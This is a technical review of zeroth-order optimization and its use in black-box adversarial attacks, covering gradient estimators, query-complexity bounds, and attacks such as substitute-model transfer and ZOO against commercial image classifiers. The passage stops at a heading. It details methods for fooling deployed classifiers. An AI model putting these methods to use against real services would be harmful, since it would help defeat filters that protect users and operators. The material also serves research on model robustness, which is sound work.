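# Gradient-free optimization in adversarial attack and defence, and its limits on large models

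## Attacking and training a model without its gradients: the basic terms

Zeroth-order (ZO) optimization minimizes or maximizes a function using its values rather than its slope, or gradient. It evaluates the function at two nearby points and uses the difference between the results to decide where to go next. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the estimation of slopes from such differences back to the 1950s. First-order (FO) optimization uses exact slopes and is usually faster, so deep learning researchers use ZO methods mainly when exact slopes are unavailable or require too many computing resources. The wider term "gradient-free" also covers random search and evolutionary methods, many of which never estimate a slope.

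A neural network is a function. An image classifier, for example, takes in a list of pixel brightness values and returns a list of scores, one for each possible class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a typical network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A final step turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be read as probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The term "weights" commonly refers to all the adjustable numbers, including the biases.

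A loss function measures the output's error as one number, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability and high when it does not. Training is a search for weights that keep the loss low over many labelled examples. The gradient guides this search. It lists, for each variable, the rate at which the loss rises when that variable increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and gradient descent repeats such steps many times.

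Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus and computes the entries for all the weights in a single pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary evaluations of the network. It requires access to the network's internals, specifically the formula of every layer and the intermediate results of the forward calculation, which must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

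### Adversarial examples

Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. For an image classifier, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) note in *ZOO*, this gives the effect of each pixel value on the scores, which is what someone trying to fool the classifier would like to know. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, while a person looking at it would still give the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the search for one as an optimization problem:

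$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$, which has as many entries as the image and can be no larger than a budget $\varepsilon$. The weights stay fixed.

"No larger" depends on the distance measure. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.01. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is then 0.01 and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 0.55. Shifting only one value, by 0.55, gives about the same $\ell_2$ distance but an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.55. Carlini and Wagner note that no such measure perfectly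 matches human judgement of similarity, and they decline to say which is best.

Some attackers instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, as *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes. This suits an attacker who cares more about stealth than about a fixed budget.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimizes the loss computed for the chosen class. Targeted attacks are harder because fewer answers count as success. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers. With only two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

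### What the attacker can see

Whether an attacker can use backpropagation depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit inputs and receive predictions. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A query is one submitted input, or more generally one evaluation of the function, and queries are the unit of work for all gradient-free methods.

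The fullest access to a model is access to its weights. The model's developer has this, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026 for developers anywhere to run on their own machines. An attacker with the weights and sufficient hardware can compute exact gradients.

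One level down, the attacker sees the scores of all classes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of Clarifai's commercial filter for indecent images, which returned a probability for any picture. Because the filter had only two classes, that probability gave the scores of both. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, add the case of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the attacker can query it without limit but cannot read its weights.

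Many services return only the top few scores. Google Cloud Vision did so when Ilyas and colleagues examined it, and the scores did not add up to 1. Suya and colleagues regard this as the most likely situation for a deployed classifier, since a service with tens of thousands of labels has little reason to send every score, but only one of the 164 attacks they surveyed was designed for it. Some language models have offered similar access. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an option to return the log probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position. This access has since narrowed. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that OpenAI's interface returned when it rejected such requests for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series.

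At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees only the label. For example, Google Photos tagged pictures without giving scores, and a face-recognition system may report only "match" or "no match". Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that use only the label are called label-only, hard-label or decision-based.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones, but there are exceptions in practice. When Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to a setting with only the top score, an existing label-only attack mostly beat it. They attribute this to how little work had been done on the top-score setting. That seems right, because an attacker can always ignore the score, so the best possible attack with a score cannot be worse than the best without one.

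Queries also cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged upwards of \$2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack needing a million queries cost about \$2,400. Rate limits slow an attacker down further, and sending many near-identical images may attract attention. Chen and colleagues use "no-box" only for attacks in which the attacker cannot query the target model at all and has to craft the image on another model, hoping it also fools the target.

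A gradient can be unavailable for reasons other than secrecy. Some systems contain parts with no useful gradient, such as hand-written rules or calls to external software. Others pass their output through a simulator that nobody can differentiate in practice. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) lists these cases and another, in which the model's owner could compute the gradient except that backpropagation needs more memory than the hardware has. The owner can then use a ZO method to save memory, even when there is no adversary.

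### Two ways to estimate a gradient

Let $f$ be a function of $d$ variables, collected in a vector $x$. The number $d$ is the dimension of the problem. The coordinate-wise gradient estimator (CGE) nudges each variable in turn:

$$\hat g_{\text{CGE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{f(x+\mu e_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\, e_i$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\mu$ is a small step size called the smoothing parameter. The randomized gradient estimator (RGE) nudges all the variables at once along a random direction $u$:

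$$\hat g_{\text{RGE}} = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\, u$$

Take $f(a,b)=a^2+3b^2$ at the point $(2,1)$, where the function equals 7. Calculus gives the true gradient as $(2a, 6b) = (4, 6)$. Set $\mu=0.1$.

The CGE uses $f(2.1,\,1)=7.41$ and $f(2,\,1.1)=7.63$. Subtracting 7 from each and dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of $(4.1,\,6.3)$, which is close to the true gradient and takes three queries. In general, the CGE requires $d+1$ queries. A two-sided version steps both ways along each variable and divides the difference by $2\mu$. It requires $2d$ queries, and in this example its four queries return exactly $(4, 6)$.

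For the RGE, suppose the random direction is $u=(1,-1)$. Then $f(2.1,\,0.9)=6.84$, the change in $f$ divided by 0.1 is $-1.6$, and the estimate is $(-1.6,\,1.6)$. This takes two queries, and would take two even with a million variables. The estimate is poor, with the wrong sign in its first entry, but a step against it still lowers the function's value. A step size of 0.1 moves the point to $(2.16,\,0.84)$, where the function is about 6.78. With the same step size, the true gradient leads to $(1.6,\,0.4)$, where the function is 3.04.

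Averaging over more directions improves the estimate. With $u=(1,1)$ the estimate is $(10.4,\,10.4)$, also bad, but the average of the two is $(4.4,\,6.0)$. This takes three queries in total, because both directions share the value at the starting point. The example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the two directions are at right angles and so cover the whole two-dimensional space. In practice one usually draws $u$ from a normal distribution and averages over far fewer directions than there are variables. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a slightly blurred copy of $f$, whose value at each point is the mean of $f$ over random nudges around it (hence "smoothing parameter"). Any single estimate can be far off, though, and the typical error grows with $d$.

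A smaller $\mu$ reduces the blur, but this too has a limit. Suppose $\mu=0.001$ and a service rounds its answers to two decimal places. It rounds $f(2.001,\,1)\approx7.004$ to 7.00 and $f(2,\,1.001)\approx7.006$ to 7.01, so the CGE returns $(0,\,10)$. Liu and colleagues warn in their 2020 primer that, in general, if the step is too small, noise in the system can swamp the difference being measured.

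Either estimate can replace the exact gradient in gradient descent, and most ZO algorithms work this way. Random search tries a change and keeps it if the result improves, without estimating the gradient. Suya and colleagues note that such methods also apply to models that have no gradient to estimate.

### Inputs and weights

The function $f$ in these formulas can stand for two very different things, and Mądry and colleagues put both into one expression:

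$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most for one image and fixed weights. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that keep the average loss low when every image has been attacked this way. The variables in the attack are the entries of $\delta$, one for each value in the image, and the variables in training are the weights.

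These numbers can differ enormously. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 variables. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that many attack papers use as their target, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 variables. A language model has billions of weights at least, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Attacking a huge model therefore need not be a huge optimization problem. A classifier a thousand times larger than Inception-v3 that took the same pictures would make each query slower, but the attacker would still have 268,203 values to adjust.

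Chen and colleagues count 536,406 evaluations for one full two-sided CGE on Inception-v3 and put each evaluation at tens of milliseconds. Even at ten milliseconds each, one after another, a single gradient takes about an hour and a half, which is slow but conceivable. For a model with a billion weights, the same calculation gives more than seven months per gradient, even if the larger model ran just as fast. *Leveraging Coordinate Momentum in SignSGD and Muon* (2025) dismisses the full coordinate-wise estimate as impractical for adjusting large models.

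Input space is comparatively small, but it can still be too large for an off-the-shelf gradient-free solver. The 2020 primer mentions one, COBYLA, that accepts at most 65,536 variables, fewer than one ImageNet picture contains. The attacker's search is easier because it only has to find a perturbation that changes the answer, not the best possible one, and there may be many such perturbations. Starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, Mądry and colleagues found numerous separate maxima with very similar loss. This suggests that the starting point matters little, but they had exact gradients and used small images, so their result does not show how many queries a black-box attacker would need.

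A language model's input is discrete text, so a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can be brightened by 0.01. An estimator that relies on small steps therefore needs a continuous stand-in for the words.

An attacker can adjust an input from outside, through a public interface, but adjusting weights by trial and error requires permission to change them, which normally means having the model on one's own machine. Each query is then a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, which uses computing time. Liu, Lang and colleagues date the main shift from adjusting inputs to adjusting weights to 2023, when researchers began fine-tuning large language models (adjusting already trained ones to a new task) with forward passes alone to save memory. They argue that earlier work on inputs had largely avoided problems with noisy estimates and the number of queries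 because it involved comparatively few dimensions.

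## Before 2017: estimating gradients from function values, and the cost of dimension

The coordinate-wise estimate began as a way of running experiments. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, considered a statistician who can measure a noisy response at any level of one input and wants the level with the highest average response. Their scheme takes one measurement slightly above the current level $x_n$ and one slightly below, then moves towards the better side:

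$$x_{n+1}=x_n+a_n\,\frac{y(x_n+c_n)-y(x_n-c_n)}{c_n}$$

Here $y$ is a noisy measurement, $c_n$ is the smoothing parameter and $a_n$ scales the step. According to *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, the main condition for the 1952 proof of convergence is that the function has a single maximum and is strongly concave, meaning it bends downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

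Repeating the two measurements for each of the $d$ variables gives the two-sided CGE. In *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025), Jin, Zhou and colleagues trace this estimator to the 1952 paper.

James Spall's *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) set out simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs two queries per step instead of $2d$. SPSA draws a random vector $\Delta$, usually with entries of $+1$ or $-1$, and measures the function at $x+c\Delta$ and $x-c\Delta$. The estimate for variable $i$ is the first measurement minus the second, divided by $2c\Delta_i$. Dividing by $+1$ or $-1$ is the same as multiplying by it, so with these directions SPSA is a two-sided RGE. Normally distributed entries violate Spall's conditions, because they can fall so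 close to zero that the average size of $1/\Delta_i$ is infinite. The RGE can use them because it multiplies by the entries instead of dividing.

*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes a test on a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. Over 80 steps, SPSA used 160 measurements and the coordinate-wise method used 65,920. After the first few steps, the two reached very similar losses. Spall concluded that one random change to all the variables is as informative for optimization as changing every variable in turn. The number of variables still matters, however, because it affects the error of the gradient estimate.

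Nesterov (2011) recalls in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that, from the early 1980s, a program could compute the whole gradient of any function built from differentiable steps, with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function. Gradient-free methods then almost disappeared from practice for several decades. Nesterov thought they were still useful where the software was old and closed, memory was limited, or a programmer's time cost more than the computer's. He analysed them with Gaussian smoothing, which replaces $f$ with the blurred copy mentioned earlier, $f_\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\mu u)]$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This copy has a gradient everywhere, even where $f$ has corners. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) is the journal version, published under the same title.

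Evolution strategies lead to nearly the same formula. Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced natural evolution strategies in 2008. Their method draws a batch of candidate solutions from a probability distribution, scores them, and adjusts the distribution to improve the expected score. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean $x$ and spread $\mu$ in every direction, the expected score is $f_\mu(x)$, and its gradient with respect to the mean is the average of $f(x+\mu u)\,u/\mu$. Subtracting $f(x)$ from each score leaves this average unchanged and turns each term into an RGE. Without the subtraction, each estimate uses a single function value and has such high variance that people seldom use it, as Liu and colleagues note in their 2020 primer.

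The word "natural" refers to rescaling the gradient to account for how much the distribution changes with each parameter. If the spread is fixed and equal in every direction, the rescaling only multiplies the step by a constant. The full method also learns a separate spread for every direction, which requires a matrix with about 4.7 million distinct entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 36 billion for an Inception-v3 input.

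### How far the estimate points from the gradient

Let $g$ be the true gradient at $x$. As $\mu$ shrinks to zero, the measured slope along a direction $u$ approaches $u\cdot g$, the exact slope in that direction. With $q$ independent Gaussian directions, the RGE becomes

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(u_i\cdot g)\,u_i$$

The entries of each $u_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so each term averages to $g$. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it is usually much too long. Its squared length is

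$$\|\hat g\|^2=\frac1{q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}(u_i\cdot g)(u_j\cdot g)(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

In the $q(q-1)$ terms where $i$ and $j$ differ, the two directions are independent, and each term averages to $g\cdot g=\|g\|^2$. The other $q$ terms have the form $(u\cdot g)^2\|u\|^2$. To average these, rotate the axes so that $g$ lies along the first one, which leaves the distribution of $u$ unchanged. The term becomes $\|g\|^2\,u_1^2\,(u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_d^2)$, where $u_1,\dots,u_d$ are now the entries of a single direction. The fourth power of a standard normal number averages 3, and each of the remaining $d-1$ products averages 1, so the total is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$. Putting the pieces together gives

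$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\frac{q(d+2)+q(q-1)}{q^2}\,\|g\|^2=\frac{q+d+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2$$

For a single direction, Nesterov's paper has the slightly looser bound $(d+4)\|g\|^2$. Random directions with entries of $+1$ and $-1$ give exactly $d\|g\|^2$, so changing the distribution saves almost nothing when $d$ is large.

On average, the part of $\hat g$ that lies along $g$ has the correct length, $\|g\|$. The excess length is all sideways. Dividing the useful length by the typical total length gives the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient:

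$$\cos\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d+1}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table's last column gives the number of queries that provide as much guaranteed progress as one step with the exact gradient, calculated as explained below.

| Variables | Directions per estimate | Typical cosine | Angle | Queries per exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 image) | 100 | 0.18 | 80° | 3,205 |
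| 268,203 (Inception-v3 input) | 100 | 0.019 | 88.9° | 271,000 |
| 7 billion (weights of a language model) | 1 | 0.000012 | 89.9993° | 14 billion |

Raising the cosine to 0.5 takes about $d/3$ directions, or 1,024 for the CIFAR-10 image. Even $d$ Gaussian directions raise it only to about 0.71, because they partly overlap. With that many queries, the CGE is the better choice because its directions do not overlap, so it recovers the whole gradient.

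More precise measurements would not help either, because the derivation already assumes exact slopes. Some software can compute the exact slope along a chosen direction without a backward pass. In their 2026 position paper, Liu and colleagues recommend this as a baseline for ZO methods. If the baseline succeeds on a task where the ZO method fails, the task is probably not the cause of the failure.

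### Why the steps must shrink

A step along a poor estimate still lowers the function if the step is short enough. Suppose that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, so that $L$ is a limit on the curvature. A step of size $\eta$ against $\hat g$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}f(x-\eta\hat g)\le f(x)-\eta\|g\|^2+\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{q+d+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2$$

The second term on the right is the gain from moving downhill. The third is the most that curvature can reduce that gain, and it grows with the squared length of the gradient estimate.

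With the exact gradient, the fraction in the third term is replaced by 1. The best step size is then $1/L$, which lowers $f$ by at least $\|g\|^2/2L$. With the estimate, the best step size and the guaranteed decrease are both multiplied by $\frac{q}{q+d+1}$, the square of the typical cosine. Keeping the step size at $1/L$ can increase $f$. For example, when $f(x)=\frac L2\|x\|^2$, a step of $1/L$ with the exact gradient reaches the minimum, but the same step with a one-direction estimate multiplies $f$ by $d+1$ on average.

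Each one-sided estimate takes $q+1$ queries, so matching the guaranteed progress of one exact step takes $(q+1)(q+d+1)/q$ queries. This is about $2d$ when $q=1$ and close to $d$ when $q$ is large but still far below $d$. For the CIFAR-10 image with $q=100$, the total is 3,205 queries, compared with 3,073 for a full one-sided CGE. Averaging over more directions improves each step but does little to reduce the total number of queries.

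SPSA probably matched the coordinate-wise method with 1/412 of the measurements because the measurements were noisy. An SPSA estimate contains an error from the random direction, which is proportional to the length of the gradient, and an error from measurement noise, which is not. The noise disturbs each entry of the SPSA estimate about as much as each entry of the coordinate-wise estimate, although SPSA uses $d$ times fewer measurements. Near a minimum, the gradient is small and noise causes most of the error, so SPSA keeps its full saving in measurements. Spall's general result is about this late stage, and he describes SPSA as most effective, relative to other methods, when measurements are noisy. Far from the minimum with exact measurements, SPSA needs about $d$ times as many steps as the coordinate-wise method, which cancels the saving.

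Jin and colleagues point out that the gradient need not be zero at the solution of a constrained problem. For example, when an adversarial perturbation has reached its size limit, the loss would still rise if the perturbation could be larger. In such cases, the error from the random directions persists to the end of the search.

### Choosing the smoothing parameter

The derivation let $\mu$ shrink to zero, which is impossible with real measurements. In the earlier example, $f(a,b)=a^2+3b^2$ at $(2,1)$, the slope in $b$ is 6. A one-sided difference gives $6+3\mu$, so the bias is $3\mu$ and grows with the step. If the service rounds its answers to two decimals, each value can be off by 0.005 and the estimated slope by up to $0.01/\mu$. The combined error is at most $3\mu+0.01/\mu$, which is smallest, about 0.35, at $\mu\approx0.058$. At $\mu=1$ the bias alone is 3, while at the earlier $\mu=0.001$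 most of the possible error comes from rounding.

As the dimension $d$ grows, the best step size $\mu$ shrinks and the remaining error grows. A Gaussian direction $u$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so a step of $\mu u$ moves the point about $\mu\sqrt d$. Over that distance, curvature can change $f$ by up to about $L\mu^2d/2$, which adds an error of up to about $L\mu d/2$ to the measured slope. If each function value can be off by $s$, the slope can be off by a further $2s/\mu$. The combined limit on the error is smallest at $\mu=2\sqrt{s/(Ld)}$, where it is about $2\sqrt{sLd}$.

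Much of the RGE's curvature error is scatter rather than bias, because the errors for $u$ and $-u$ cancel on average. If $f$ is quadratic, they cancel completely, and the blurred copy has the same gradient as $f$. Bias appears when the curvature varies. Assuming only the limit $L$, Nesterov proves that the blurred copy's gradient differs from the true one by at most $\frac{\mu}{2}L(d+3)^{3/2}$. A two-sided difference removes the quadratic error from every estimate, not just from the average.

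When function values are exact apart from rounding error, a suitable $\mu$ is easy to find. Nesterov ran his method on a smooth convex test function with $\mu=8.9\times10^{-6}$ and again with exact slopes along the random directions. At the strictest accuracy, the two versions took 31,058 and 31,055 blocks of $d$ steps. Ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps, so the random method needed about $4d$ times as many. Nesterov suggests that the factor of 4 comes from his cautious step size, $1/(4(d+4)L)$.

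Persistent measurement noise is harder to overcome because the search has to reduce $\mu$ over time to remove the bias, but each reduction amplifies the noise. According to Spall, the distance to the optimum typically falls as $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ steps, compared with $k^{-1/2}$ for methods that observe noisy gradients directly. Getting ten times closer takes a thousand times as many steps instead of a hundred.

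### Upper and lower bounds on queries

An upper bound is a guarantee for a particular method. Nesterov's main upper bound covers convex functions, which have no local minimum worse than the global one. If the curvature is at most $L$, the function values are exact and the search starts at distance $R$ from a minimum, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value, on average, in order $dLR^2/\varepsilon$ steps. Gradient descent takes order $LR^2/\varepsilon$ steps. Nesterov and Spokoiny summarize the result by saying that such methods usually need at most $d$ times more iterations than gradient methods.

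The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the comparable guarantees for networks cover only reaching a point where the gradient is small, which may not be a good minimum. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved such a guarantee for noisy function values, assuming that the function is bounded below and has limited curvature. Their method brings the expected squared length of the gradient below $\varepsilon$ in order $d/\varepsilon^2$ steps, compared with order $1/\varepsilon^2$ when noisy gradients are available.

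"Of order $d$ more queries" means that the ratio of queries to gradient descent steps grows in proportion to $d$, up to a constant such as Nesterov's 4 or the two queries per step. Ignoring the constant, a problem that takes gradient descent 100 steps would take 307,200 queries with 3,072 variables, 26.8 million with 268,203, and 700 billion with seven billion. At Clarifai's price of \$2.40 per thousand queries, the first two would cost about \$740 and \$64,000.

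In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved a lower bound on the error of any gradient-free method when each query returns the function value plus fresh random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $T$ queries, the expected error is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/T}$ on some function in the class, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least order $d\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. This holds even for strongly convex functions with limited curvature, which are among the easiest to minimize. On these functions, the error of methods with noisy gradients falls as $1/T$, so the slowdown from lacking gradients is more than a factor of $d$. They note that without noise, gradient-free methods can match the rates of gradient methods up to a modest power of $d$.

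Their proof places the minimum at an unknown corner of a small $d$-dimensional cube, chosen from a set of at least $2^{d/8}$ corners. The candidate functions are so alike that a noisy value gives little information about which corner has the minimum. The same construction also applies to queries that only compare two points. A "better" or "worse" answer carries at most one bit of information, so telling $2^{d/8}$ corners apart takes at least $d/8$ answers, even if every answer is correct.

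Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied an easier form of noise, in which a method can evaluate two points on the same random sample. For example, two versions of a network can be run on the same batch of training images, so that much of the noise from the choice of batch cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. For convex functions whose gradients are bounded in average size, a method with two evaluations per sample can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in order $d/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, against $1/\varepsilon^2$ with gradients. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on $d/\varepsilon^2$ by more than a constant factor in the standard Euclidean case. With only one evaluation per sample, the number of iterations needed can rise to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

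The proof of the two-point lower bound uses linear functions, which have no curvature, so the difficulty is in finding the direction of descent. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing their results with this setting, because the noise behaves differently. The two-point setting, where both evaluations share the same random sample, is closer to training on stored data, while theirs, where each evaluation has fresh noise, is closer to an online service that adds new noise to every answer.

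### What the bounds leave open, and the outlook in 2017

These lower bounds apply to the hardest function in a class, and a particular function may be much easier. *ConMeZO* (Behric, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the known exceptions to the dependence on $d$: sparsity, where only a few variables matter, and low-rank curvature, where the function bends in only a few directions.

Low-rank curvature helps because most movement perpendicular to the gradient then leaves the function unchanged. Suppose that a quadratic function of 268,203 variables has curvature $L$ in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. A one-direction estimate still has a cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient, but nearly all of its excess length lies along flat directions. With the actual curvatures, the step-size calculation gives a safe step of $1/(102L)$ instead of $1/(268{,}205L)$. The search then needs about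 102 steps for each step of exact gradient descent.

The relevant quantity is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues show in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* that gradient descent on a quadratic function is stable for step sizes below 2 divided by the largest curvature, while the ZO version is stable only up to about 2 divided by the sum. In the worst case, all $d$ directions have equal curvature, so the sum is $d$ times the largest curvature and the ZO limit is about $d$ times smaller. Dividing the sum by the largest curvature gives one measure of effective rank, which researchers later used to explain why language models can be fine-tuned with forward passes. Prior knowledge of the gradient can also help, such as knowing that its entries for neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

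Little of this work supported using gradient-free methods in high dimensions in 2017. Spall's successes involved problems such as the 412-weight controller and the timing of traffic signals, and he advised using gradients wherever they were conveniently and reliably available. Nesterov, who wanted to revive gradient-free methods, acknowledged "very serious theoretical objections" to them. The main objection was that automatic differentiation could compute an exact gradient with only as much computation as a few function evaluations, while a gradient-free method needed around $d$ evaluations for the same guaranteed progress. Even in 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that people often dismissed ZO methods as fundamentally unscalable. However, an attacker without access to gradients could not use automatic differentiation, and the lower bounds did not show that a trained image classifier was anywhere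 near the worst case.

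## 2017–2018: adversarial images made with estimated gradients

In 2016, attackers who could not compute a target model's gradient usually trained a substitute model to imitate the target, used the substitute's gradient to make adversarial images, and hoped that these would also fool the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that ran on the company MetaMind's servers and returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits by hand, had MetaMind's model label them and trained a substitute on the results. They then made a new image from each digit by shifting every pixel by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in whichever direction raised the substitute's score for that digit's label. They had MetaMind's model label the new images, retrained the substitute and repeated the process, doubling the collection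 each time until it held 6,400 images.

The finished substitute recognized only 67% of real test digits, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples the team made with it. The rate was 84.24% when they started from 150 images in a standard test set instead. This method is efficient for an attacker with many images to alter, because one substitute works for all of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on an Amazon classifier and 88.94% on a Google one after only 800 queries.

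Transfer is less reliable when the classifier is large and the attacker wants a particular label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet classifiers. When they made untargeted examples for one classifier, another correctly classified only 5% to 39% of them. When they made examples to produce a chosen label, another classifier returned that label for at most 4% of them. The five models' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so one model's gradient is a poor estimate of another's.

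Optimizing images against four classifiers at once raised the targeted success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. Liu and colleagues judged that Clarifai's commercial service gave 18% of such images a label close to the chosen one. The changes to the images were fairly large, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 brightness levels out of 255.

A few researchers had already searched for adversarial images by querying the target model directly. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used a greedy local search to choose a small set of the most effective pixels to alter. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the most successful version on CIFAR-10 fooled the classifier on 70% of images and took 17,000 queries on average.

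### ZOO: coordinate descent on the target model

Chen and colleagues did without a substitute and estimated the target's own gradient. Their attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization"), adapts a white-box objective that Carlini and Wagner had designed, so that it uses only the model's output scores:

$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^d}\ \|x-x_0\|_2^2+c\,f(x,t),\qquad f(x,t)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\ne t}\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x),\ -\kappa\Big\}$$

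Here $x_0$ is the original image, $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $F_i(x)$ is the model's score for class $i$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between fooling the model and staying close to the original. With the margin $\kappa$ at 0, as in most of the experiments, $f$ is positive until class $t$ has the highest score and zero from then on, which leaves only the distance to the original image to reduce. The flat part at zero makes $f$ a "hinge" loss.

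The logarithms matter because a trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano". The model initially gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. Suppose a small change to the image doubles the piano's probability to 0.0012%. The difference between the two probabilities barely changes, from 0.969994 to 0.969988, but the difference between their natural logarithms falls from 11.99 to 11.30.

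In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out that the logarithm of each probability equals the network's raw score plus a constant that is the same for every class. The constant cancels when one class's log probability is subtracted from another's, so an attacker who sees precise probabilities can compute the same loss as a white-box attacker and lacks only its gradient.

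A full two-sided gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO uses coordinate descent instead. At each iteration it picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, and updates only those values. Adam, a standard optimizer, sets the size of each update using running averages of that variable's slope and squared slope. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which adds an estimate of the curvature, but Adam was usually faster and changed the image less.

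They set the smoothing parameter to 0.0001. This is about a fortieth of the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image file can store, so the attack in this form needs a model that accepts unrounded pixel values.

For Inception-v3, ZOO also reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. It searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, then enlarges it to 299 × 299 by interpolation and adds it to the full-resolution picture. Sometimes no perturbation this coarse will work, so for difficult images ZOO enlarges the grid during the search to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. The largest grid has 49,152 values. ZOO chooses among them by importance sampling, which picks values more often in regions where the perturbation has already grown large. These regions tend to be around the main object.

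### ZOO's results and query bill

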